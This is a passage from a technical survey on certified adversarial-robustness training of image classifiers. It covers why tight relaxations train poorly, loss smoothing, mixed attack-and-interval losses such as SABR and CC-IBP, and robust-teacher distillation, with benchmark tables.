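The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises through zero. The interval bound, ReLU(w − 1) + 1, is continuous. It stays at 1 until w reaches 1, then rises with w, and in this example it equals the true minimum.

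Balauca and colleagues consider a gradient method that minimizes the DeepPoly value. Starting at w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.2, w moves to 0.3, then 0.1, then −0.1. The value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then jumps to 1, although the gradient at w = 0.1 gave no indication of a nearby jump. The slope is now zero, so the method stays at w = −0.1, where the value is twice as high as at the start.

The jump also causes trouble when training has to raise a lower bound, which is the more common case in certified training. At w = 0.05 the bound is 0.05 and the gradient points towards larger w, so w has to grow to 1 before the bound reaches 1. Decreasing w by 0.05 would raise the bound to 1 immediately. The true minimum is 1 throughout, so the optimiser is responding to an artefact of the relaxation.

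hBox jumps for a different reason. Jovanović and colleagues take two identical copies of this ReLU and subtract one from the other, which always gives zero. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives each its own interval from 0 to 1 + w, so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, hBox switches to their exact linear form, the two copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

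DeepZ has no jumps. Both of its lines have slope u/(u − l), which approaches 1 as l approaches zero and 0 as u approaches zero, so the relaxation turns smoothly into the exact function when a neuron becomes stable. Jovanović and colleagues proved that IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights for any network of this type.

They also tested the effect of jumps by loosening IBP in two ways. One version widened every interval by a constant ω on each side before each ReLU. The other widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that repeatedly grew and jumped back down, with F jumps per unit, so it was always at least as tight as the first. With ω = 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs. The jumping version reached 78.3% with F = 1, 68.0% with F = 100 and 11.3% with F = 1,000, which is no better than giving every image the same answer.

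The benefit of extra tightness therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined training. However, raising F also multiplies the slope between jumps by 1 + ωF, so very large gradients could explain part of the collapse. With ω at 0.5 or below, the number of jumps hardly mattered.

### Sensitivity and smoothness

DeepZ is continuous and tight, yet it trained the worst network in the table. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and write the final bound as a function of δ. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear, because intervals pass through the later layers by multiplication with fixed weights, addition and ReLUs.

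DeepZ and CROWN multiply by u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on δ. The result is a ratio of polynomials. The next layer adds up many such ratios with different denominators, which raises the degree, and its own ReLUs multiply the sum by new ratios. With M neurons per layer and B hidden layers after the first, the degree can reach

2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

For a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons, this is more than a trillion. CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from intervals, which removes the factor 3ᴮ but not the growth with M. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

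The formula gives only an upper limit, and a polynomial of very high degree can still be almost straight over the range that matters. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients also matter, but could not bound them. They show an example in which gradient descent on DeepZ stops at a poor local optimum while IBP reaches a better value. They chose that network from a set of random ones because it illustrated the problem best, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

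In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined the loss surface during training by measuring how much the loss varied along the gradient direction at each step and how much the gradient changed between steps. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's dual started with a loss of 0.85 and IBP with 1.64, as expected from the dual's tighter relaxation, but IBP had the lower loss by the time the radius reached its final value of 8/255. Throughout training, IBP's loss varied little along the gradient, while the dual and CROWN-IBP with β = 1 had large variations and unstable gradients.

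This explains why the radius matters. At a small radius, the tighter bound gives training an early advantage, and the network needs little further adjustment. At a large radius, the optimiser has to keep adjusting the network as ε grows, and a rough loss surface makes each adjustment less reliable.

Lee and colleagues support this with a theorem that limits how much the loss gradient can change between two steps. Every linear relaxation bounds a margin by a function g·x′ + b, where x′ is the perturbed image, and two of the three terms in the limit depend on how g changes with the weights. Intervals do not track dependence on the image, so g is zero and those two terms vanish.

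The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that b changes smoothly. When g is zero, b is IBP's entire bound, so this assumes much of what the argument is meant to show. Jovanović and colleagues also objected that the discontinuous relaxations violate the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not explain most of the methods they compared. The measurements made during training do not depend on the theorem.

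Lee and colleagues then developed a training method designed to be both tight and smooth. They started from CROWN-IBP and found that the loss surface became smoother when more of the lower lines had slope zero. But setting all the slopes to zero made the bound too loose, so their method chooses new slopes at each training step. It starts from random slopes and takes one large gradient step to tighten the bound, which leaves every slope at 0 or 1, with most at 0. The table gives certified accuracies on the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, with each trained network certified using its own training bound.

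| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Wong and Kolter's dual | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The dual leads IBP by almost seven percentage points at a radius of 2/255 but is behind it at 6/255. The new method has the highest certified accuracy from 4/255 upwards, which supports the idea that smoothness matters, but its advantage over IBP at the two largest radii is small. On a larger network at 8/255, it reached 31.56%, below the 33.06% that Zhang and colleagues had obtained by moving from CROWN-IBP to intervals during training. Zhang and colleagues thought their schedule worked because the tight bound gave IBP a good starting point. Lee and colleagues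 argue that it works because the smoother interval loss takes over before the network becomes too specialised to small perturbations.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations and made more than a dozen variants. For instance, they removed CROWN's switch between lower lines by always using the ReLU's input as the lower line. This created a new jump in the bound at the point where a neuron becomes always off. Using the same line for neurons that are always off removed this jump but made the bound extremely loose. None of the variants outperformed IBP.

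### A convergence theorem for intervals

None of this proves that training on intervals succeeds. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first such proof, for a much simplified setting:

- The network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs and separates two classes.
- The first layer's weights start at random and training adjusts only these. The output weights are random signs that stay fixed.
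- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- No permitted perturbation can make two training images proportional to each other.

If the radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss falls exponentially and interval bounds eventually certify every training image. The bounds then give the exact robust accuracy on the training set, which is 100%. The theorem does not cover test images.

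The limit on the radius is severe. With n training images of d pixel values each, one of the conditions has the form

ε ≤ constant · δ²λ² / (d²·⁵ · n³)

where λ depends on how distinguishable the training images are to the network at the start. For 10,000 MNIST images, the denominator is about 10¹⁹, so the theorem covers only radii far below those in any benchmark.

A wider network does not remove this limit. The proof requires every neuron's weights to stay close to their starting values, and it can guarantee this for a training time that grows with √m, where m is the width. But the initial interval loss also grows with ε√m, and a higher initial loss takes longer to eliminate. Above a certain radius ε, the training time needed grows as fast as the time the proof guarantees. In normal training, ε is zero, so extra width is enough.

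Wang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, and at larger radii the networks did no better than chance. They kept ε fixed throughout, so the experiment supports the need for a gradual schedule but provides little evidence about training that uses one. The theorem also does not compare intervals with other relaxations, so it cannot show that intervals are easier to train on.

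### Smoothing the loss

If roughness is what spoils training on tight relaxations, smoothing the loss should help them. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ

They proved that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima shallower. On one small network, smoothing with σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

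In the one-neuron example, smoothing with σ = 0.5 makes the abrupt change at zero gradual. The smoothed DeepPoly value is lowest at about w = 0.26, so a method that starts at w = 0.5 and lowers the value in small steps stops there instead of continuing past zero.

The exact average is too expensive to compute for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) needs no gradients of the loss. It draws random shifts e, computes the loss at θ + e and θ − e, and estimates the gradient as

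sum over all shifts of e · [ L(θ + e) − L(θ − e) ]

up to a constant factor. At w = 0 in the example, a shift of 0.5 gives a value of 0.5 on the right and 1 on the left. The difference correctly indicates that the value is lower on the right. PGPE also adjusts σ during training.

Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) computes ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights and averages them. It works with as few as two samples per step, and Balauca and colleagues found it up to 40 times faster than PGPE. However, gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about the jump. At w = 0, half the samples have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so RGS returns 0.5 on average, while the true slope of the smoothed value is about −0.3. They acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss. Any success with RGS is therefore better evidence about the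 effect of sensitivity on training than about the effect of jumps.

They first used PGPE on CNN3, a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. The table compares ordinary gradient training with PGPE.

| Dataset | ε | IBP, gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, gradient | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
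| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

In every row, IBP has higher certified accuracy than DeepPoly with ordinary gradients and lower certified accuracy with PGPE. The explanation predicts this reversal, but much of it comes from IBP getting worse. PGPE is a weak optimiser because its 256 loss evaluations per step explore only 128 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. IBP's loss is already smooth, so it gains nothing from PGPE to offset the weaker optimisation. At the larger radii, DeepPoly with PGPE still does worse than IBP with ordinary gradients.

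The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, unlike the gradient runs, so smoothing may not explain all of DeepPoly's gain. RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same starting procedure and schedule as gradient training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%.

PGPE needs only the value of the loss, so it can also train on bounds that software cannot readily differentiate. Balauca and colleagues used it with α-CROWN, which searches for good lower lines, to train a network with 1,100 parameters. The network reached 85.15% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, compared with 85.00% using DeepPoly and PGPE, a difference of 15 test images.

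### Larger networks, larger radii and cost

RGS made it possible to train CNN5, a five-layer network, and a wider version called CNN5-L. The main competitor was MTL-IBP, which mixes an interval loss with an adversarial one. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Network | Parameters | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
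| CNN5 | 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | DeepPoly with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |

DeepPoly with RGS has the highest certified and standard accuracy on both smaller architectures. CNN5-L trained this way also beats CNN7 trained with IBP, despite having less than a tenth as many parameters. At this radius, most of DeepPoly's lead over IBP on CNN5 comes from its tighter bound. DeepPoly was already almost eight percentage points ahead without RGS, and adding RGS increased the lead by less than two.

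At 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 25.25% of images on CNN5, fewer than IBP (29.12%) or MTL-IBP (29.62%). When Balauca and colleagues instead took the finished IBP network and continued training it with DeepPoly and RGS, certified accuracy rose only to 29.25%. The same approach worked better on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where it raised IBP's certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%, matching MTL-IBP.

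Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii produce so many unstable neurons that a network must be strongly simplified before any verifier can handle it. Training on intervals enforces this simplification, but training on DeepPoly does not enforce it enough. If so, the looseness of intervals is itself useful at 8/255, and a smoother loss would not be enough for tight relaxations to outperform intervals. They did not test this separately, and they leave open whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

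DeepPoly with RGS required too much computation to use on CNN7, which has about 60 times as many parameters as CNN5, so nobody knows whether its advantage at 2/255 would persist there. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took about an hour with IBP and just over three hours with MTL-IBP on a single GPU. DeepPoly with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs. Most of that computation comes from DeepPoly itself, since RGS only doubles the computation per step. PGPE would have needed an estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch even on CNN5.

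Tighter relaxations have not replaced interval bound propagation (IBP) in image classification since then. Two papers from June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe IBP as the basis of the leading training methods.

Researchers do train on tight bounds in control, where a network steers a machine and the proof concerns properties such as stability. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes training on the linear bounds from α,β-CROWN. If a bound is too loose on some region of the machine's possible states, the procedure splits that region and trains on the parts, as branch and bound does in verification. For a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Splitting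 is practical in control because a controller typically has a few inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

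## Losses that combine attacks with interval bounds, 2020–2026

Certified training began with losses that are upper bounds on the robust loss. An upper bound is useful if it also serves as the certificate, but it is unnecessary when a branch-and-bound verifier checks the finished network, because the verifier's proofs are valid however the network was trained. The training loss may therefore underestimate the worst case on some images, as long as training produces an accurate network that the verifier can check within its time limit.

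Training on intervals alone simplifies the network more than the verifier requires, which lowers standard accuracy. Adversarial training doesn't simplify it enough. From 2020, researchers developed losses that combine the two approaches. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, these losses raised certified accuracy from about 56% with intervals alone to 65%. At 8/255, the best published result for a ReLU network has risen by less than one percentage point since 2021.

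### Attacks on hidden layers and a penalty on looseness

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, moves the attack from the pixels into the network. It trains in stages:

1. The attack perturbs the image, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Training freezes the first layer and computes a convex set that contains everything this layer can output. The attack searches the set for the values with the highest loss, and the later layers train on what it finds.
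3. Training freezes the next layer too, moves the set one layer deeper, and repeats the attack there.

The attack may choose hidden values that no permitted image produces. For example, in the two-ReLU network z = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), a zonotope lets both ReLUs output 1.5. The later layers therefore learn to withstand the relaxation's errors as well as real perturbations. The loss is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the attack may miss the worst point in the set.

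IBP-R, from 2022, leaves the attack on the pixels and adds a penalty for looseness. De Palma, who was also one of the inventors of IBP-R, gives the penalty as a sum of products of interval bounds. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

loss at the attacked image + λ · Σ u·|l|, summed over the unstable neurons

The product u·|l| is twice the area of a neuron's triangle relaxation, so a stable neuron adds nothing. In the two-ReLU network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so each adds 4. The attack also searches a larger box than the one used for certification.

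COLT reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, far above any earlier result from interval bounds or linear relaxations. At 8/255, COLT reached only 27.50% and IBP-R 27.55%, while plain IBP had already reached 34.97%. Both COLT and IBP-R depend heavily on the verifier, which succeeds only when the perturbation box is small.

### Intervals over a small box

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) was the first of these methods to do well at both radii. It computes interval bounds as IBP does, but over a smaller box. An attack first finds a point x_adv with a high loss. SABR then places a box of radius λε around x_adv, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts it inwards if part of it would lie outside B(x, ε). The training loss is the cross-entropy on the interval margins for this box.

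In the two-ReLU network, suppose that the attack finds the point (1, 0), where the margin is 1.5. With λ = 0.25, the small box has radius 0.25 and moves inwards to the centre (0.75, 0):

1. x1 lies between 0.5 and 1, and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25.
2. Both ReLU inputs lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are stable.
3. The margin is at least 3.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 1.0.

The SABR margin in this example is 1.5 − 2λ, which falls linearly from the attack's value of 1.5 at λ = 0 to IBP's value of −0.5 over the full box at λ = 1.

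The small box does not cover every permitted perturbation, so the SABR margin can be higher than the true minimum. Müller and colleagues accepted this because interval errors accumulate from layer to layer, and starting with a smaller box reduces them. They also used ReLU shrinking, which shrinks the intervals by a constant factor before each activation.

TAPS, by Mao and colleagues (2023), splits the network into two parts. Intervals pass through the first part and produce a box of hidden values, which an attack then searches for the values that make the remaining layers perform worst. The attack tends to underestimate the worst case, which offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. COLT also attacks hidden values, but it freezes the earlier layers, while TAPS connects the gradients so that both parts train together. STAPS uses the same method but starts from SABR's small box.

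TAPS needs more computation than SABR because it runs a separate attack for each class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) compares their training times. SABR takes about (M + 2)·T per batch, where T is the time for normal training and M is the number of attack steps. For TAPS, the attack's share of that time is multiplied by the number of classes, which is 10 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on TinyImageNet, although the attack runs only through the later layers.

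### Expressive losses

SABR suggested that the exact way of combining attacks and intervals might matter less than being able to adjust the mixture. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, turned this idea into a definition. A family of losses with a parameter α between 0 and 1 is expressive if

- at α = 0 it equals the loss at the attacked image,
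- at α = 1 it equals the loss computed from the relaxation's margins,
- it always lies between these two values, and
- it rises continuously as α rises.

They call α the over-approximation coefficient, and proved that SABR is expressive with α = λ. To test whether expressivity is enough, they built three losses that are about as simple as the definition permits. Let z_adv be the margins at the attacked image and z_IBP the interval margins over the full box, with L(z_adv) and L(z_IBP) the corresponding cross-entropies:

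| Method | What it mixes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | Margins | L( (1 − α)·z_adv + α·z_IBP ) |
| MTL-IBP | Losses | (1 − α)·L(z_adv) + α·L(z_IBP) |
| Exp-IBP | Logarithms of the losses | L(z_adv)^(1 − α) · L(z_IBP)^α |

CC stands for convex combination and MTL for multi-task learning, because MTL-IBP treats resistance to attacks and verifiability as two tasks with adjustable weights.

In the two-ReLU network, z_adv is 1.5 and z_IBP is −0.5. With α = 0.25, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.0, the same margin SABR gets with a quarter of the radius. The loss at that margin is 0.31, compared with 0.39 for MTL-IBP, 0.30 for Exp-IBP, 0.20 for the attack alone and 0.97 for full intervals.

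CC-IBP and SABR behave differently when the attack fails. The attack stuck at (−0.8, 0.1) returned a margin of 3.5. Both ReLUs are off throughout SABR's small box around that point, so SABR's margin is also 3.5 and provides no training signal about the on states. CC-IBP still includes the full box, so its margin is lower, at 0.75 × 3.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5. The resulting loss of 0.08 is below the true robust loss of 0.20, but its gradient still pushes the network towards tighter intervals.

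CC-IBP and MTL-IBP differ in how they treat images that already resist attacks. Suppose an image has a margin z_adv of 6 under attack and a margin z_IBP of −20 under interval bounds, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP mixes the two into a margin of 5.74, which gives a loss of only 0.003, so the image hardly influences training. MTL-IBP mixes the losses instead. The interval loss is about 20, so it adds 0.2 to the total even after being multiplied by α. MTL-IBP therefore puts more pressure on verifiability at the same α. De Palma and colleagues proved that, with cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses.

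The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracies that each method's inventors originally reported. The figures for IBP-R and SABR at 2/255 are derived from De Palma's list of each method's gain over the best earlier result. Architectures and verification times differ somewhat between methods.

| Method | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
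|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT (2020) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.70% | 27.50% |
| IBP-R (2022) | 78.19% | 61.97% | 52.74% | 27.55% |
| SABR (2023) | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| STAPS (2023) | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| CC-IBP (2023) | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| Exp-IBP (2023) | 80.61% | 61.65% | 53.97% | 35.04% |

The simple mixtures do at least as well as the more elaborate SABR and STAPS, except that Exp-IBP has lower certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, all the methods from SABR onwards have nearly the same certified accuracy as plain IBP, but their standard accuracy is three to five percentage points higher than IBP's 48.94%. SortNet, a specialised architecture whose outputs never change by more than the input does, certifies 40.39% at this radius, more than any ReLU network in the table. It is well behind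 at 2/255, where it certifies 56.94%.

The gains were larger on TinyImageNet at 1/255. STAPS had reached 28.98% standard and 22.16% certified accuracy, and CC-IBP raised these to 38.61% and 26.39%. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it reached 38.68% and 25.85%, so most of the improvement came from better settings.

On TinyImageNet and on ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the three new losses beat the earlier certified accuracies even with incomplete verifiers, which need less computation, so complete verification does not account for all of the improvement. On the shrunken ImageNet, Exp-IBP reached a standard accuracy of 22.73% and a certified accuracy of 13.30%, compared with 15.96% and 6.13% for the original IBP. Complete verification took so much computation on this dataset that De Palma and colleagues tried it only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05. They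 think smaller values might have done better and that the restriction favoured Exp-IBP.

### Is expressivity what matters?

Mixtures of this kind existed before the definition. Gowal and colleagues combined interval loss with loss on the unperturbed image, and Fan and Li (2021) combined it with adversarial loss. Fan and Li's method, AdvIBP, balances the two with a special optimiser and reached certified accuracies of 48.34% at 2/255 and 33.43% at 8/255. As a baseline, they trained a network on what is now called the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5, one stage at a time as in COLT. Interval bounds certified 26.22% of images at 8/255 for this baseline. De Palma and colleagues used the same loss and α without the stages and got 34.61%. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged training and to their own use of the initialisation and penalties from Shi and colleagues.

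An expressive loss is therefore not sufficient for good results. Whether it is necessary seems to depend on the radius. IBP-R is not expressive, because increasing its penalty never turns its loss into the interval loss. When De Palma retrained the methods with the same code, IBP-R certified 25.95% of TinyImageNet images on average and MTL-IBP certified 26.37%, a difference well within the uncertainty of the runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R certified 60.84%, against 63.21% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it was almost eight percentage points behind in the original results in the table. Expressivity appears to help most when good results require a large share of the interval loss, which IBP-R cannot provide.

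The training runs also depart from the definition. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the attack in CC-IBP searches a box 2.1 times as large as the one used for certification. The attacked image can lie outside the permitted perturbations, so its loss may no longer be a lower bound on the robust loss.

### How α depends on the radius

De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training, although the radius still rises gradually. As α increases, standard accuracy falls steadily, while the share of images that intervals can certify usually rises. Certified accuracy under branch and bound can rise and then fall, because past some point a larger α lowers accuracy by making the network simpler than the verifier requires.

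The best values on CIFAR-10 differ greatly between the two radii:

| Method | Best α, ε = 2/255 | Best α, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Exp-IBP | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| SABR (as λ) | 0.01 | 0.7 |

At 2/255, the SABR box has only 1% of the full radius, and CC-IBP gives the attack 99% of the weight. Even a small weight on the interval bounds can have a strong effect because interval margins can be far below zero, as in the example with −20. Exp-IBP needs a larger α because it multiplies powers of the losses, which weakens the influence of a very large interval loss. At 2/255, it works well only when α is in a narrow range around 0.1.

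At 8/255, the interval term needs about half of the weight. Branch and bound is less effective at this radius, so training has to do more to make the network verifiable. Mixing also helps less, since a loss with α = 0.5 has much of IBP's simplifying effect. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also identifies λ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP as among the settings that most affect the balance between standard and certified accuracy.

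### A more accurate loss is not always a better one

Müller and colleagues designed SABR, and Mao and colleagues designed TAPS, to approximate the robust loss more accurately than either an attack or interval bounds could. De Palma and colleagues found that a more accurate approximation does not always help.

Researchers set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CNN7 on the rest with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α for each radius. For each network, they compared the loss used in training with an estimate of the exact robust loss on 100 of the held-out images. They computed the estimate from the bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds on each margin.

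The network with the lowest sum of standard loss and estimated robust loss was often not the one whose training loss was closest to the robust loss estimate. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best networks by this sum were trained with losses above the estimate, and at 8/255 with losses below it.

The result at 2/255 is stronger evidence than the result at 8/255. Branch and bound that stops early gives an estimate at or above the true robust loss, so a training loss above that estimate must also exceed the true loss. At 8/255, the training loss is below the estimate but could still be close to the true loss. The training loss may exceed the true loss at 2/255 because it has to make the network easy to verify as well as measure how bad the worst perturbation is, and overestimating the worst case pushes training towards tighter bounds.

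### Distilling a robust teacher's features

The mixed losses still produce less accurate networks than adversarial training. In February 2026, De Palma tried to recover some of the missing accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Distillation is usually used to compress a large network into a small one, but here both networks have the same CNN7 architecture. De Palma trained the teacher adversarially and froze it, then trained the student to be verifiable.

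The method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer. Write h for the student's features and t for the teacher's features on the unperturbed image. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t under every permitted perturbation. The largest squared distance over the box is as hard to compute as the robust loss, so CC-Dist approximates it as CC-IBP approximates the margin. For each feature, it mixes the value at the attacked image with the interval bounds:

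lower end = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·(interval lower bound)

upper end = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·(interval upper bound)

It takes whichever end lies farther from the teacher's value, squares that distance, and adds up the results over all features to give a distillation loss R. The full training loss is

CC-IBP loss + β·R, with β = 5/(number of features)

In the two-ReLU network, the features are the two ReLU outputs. Each equals 1 at the attacked point (1, 0) and has interval bounds of 0 and 2. With α = 0.25, each feature's range is 0.75 to 1.25. If the teacher's features are both 0.5, the farther end of each range is 0.75 away, so R = 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. Using only the attacked point would give R = 0.5, and using the full intervals would give R = 4.5. The same ranges also give the CC-IBP margin, 3.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 1.0. De Palma proved that the feature ranges give the CC-IBP margin whenever the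 last layer is linear, so both parts of the loss use the same ranges.

The results below are averages over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals where given. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset | ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% ± 0.29 | 63.51% ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% ± 0.15 | 64.43% ± 0.24 |
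| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% ± 0.32 | 34.89% ± 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% ± 0.25 | 35.05% ± 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% ± 0.40 | 26.45% ± 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% ± 0.21 | 27.61% ± 0.21 |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, standard and certified accuracy both clearly improve. At 8/255, standard accuracy rises by about one percentage point, but the difference in certified accuracy is well within the uncertainty. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy rises from 13.56% to 14.12%.

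De Palma added similar distillation terms to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised the standard accuracy of all three by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. At 8/255, it made no clear difference to the standard or certified accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP. De Palma attributes this to the teacher and student being much less alike at the larger radius. A later section examines this gap and its bearing on the accuracy lost to verifiability.

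The teacher's robustness matters. At 2/255, using a normally trained teacher hardly changed the student's standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. However, on TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher was more accurate and more robust than the CNN7 teacher, but its student had lower standard and certified accuracy. De Palma trained the ResNet teachers for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the CNN7 teacher, and thinks longer training might help.

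The elaborate form of R matters less at the small radius. At 2/255, matching the features only at the attacked image gave a certified accuracy of 64.22%, and matching them only at the unperturbed image gave 64.50%. With α = 0.01, the intervals have little influence on R.

Distillation adds little to training time on CIFAR-10. A CC-Dist run took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, plus 37 minutes for the teacher. Verification takes much longer than training, and distillation makes it harder. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, De Palma estimates 30 hours to verify the whole CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 20 hours for CC-IBP.

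### Distilling a robust teacher's outputs

AD-CERT, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced in June 2026, uses the teacher in a simpler way. It starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial loss with a comparison of class probabilities:

(1 − α) · KL( teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv ) + α · L(z_IBP)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p holds the teacher's class probabilities and q the student's. It is zero when the two are equal. The student is given the attacked image and the teacher the original, so the student learns to match the teacher's output on the original image even when its own input is attacked. The interval term does not involve the teacher.

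The first term amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels, because the two losses differ only by a constant. With ordinary labels, adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but with these soft labels it is lowest when the margin between two classes equals the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities for them. If the teacher gives the true class 90% and its only rival 10%, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother because it does not reward ever larger margins.

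AD-CERT is not expressive in the strict sense. In the two-ReLU network, the attacked margin of 1.5 gives the true class a probability of about 82%. The divergence from that teacher is 0.03, while the loss at the attacked image is 0.20. At α = 0, the AD-CERT loss is therefore below the lowest value the definition allows.

The table compares the published results of the two distillation methods. The CC-Dist figures come from the first of De Palma's six runs.

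| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy, CC-Dist | Certified accuracy, CC-Dist | Standard accuracy, AD-CERT | Certified accuracy, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.13% | 35.52% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.78% | 27.88% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

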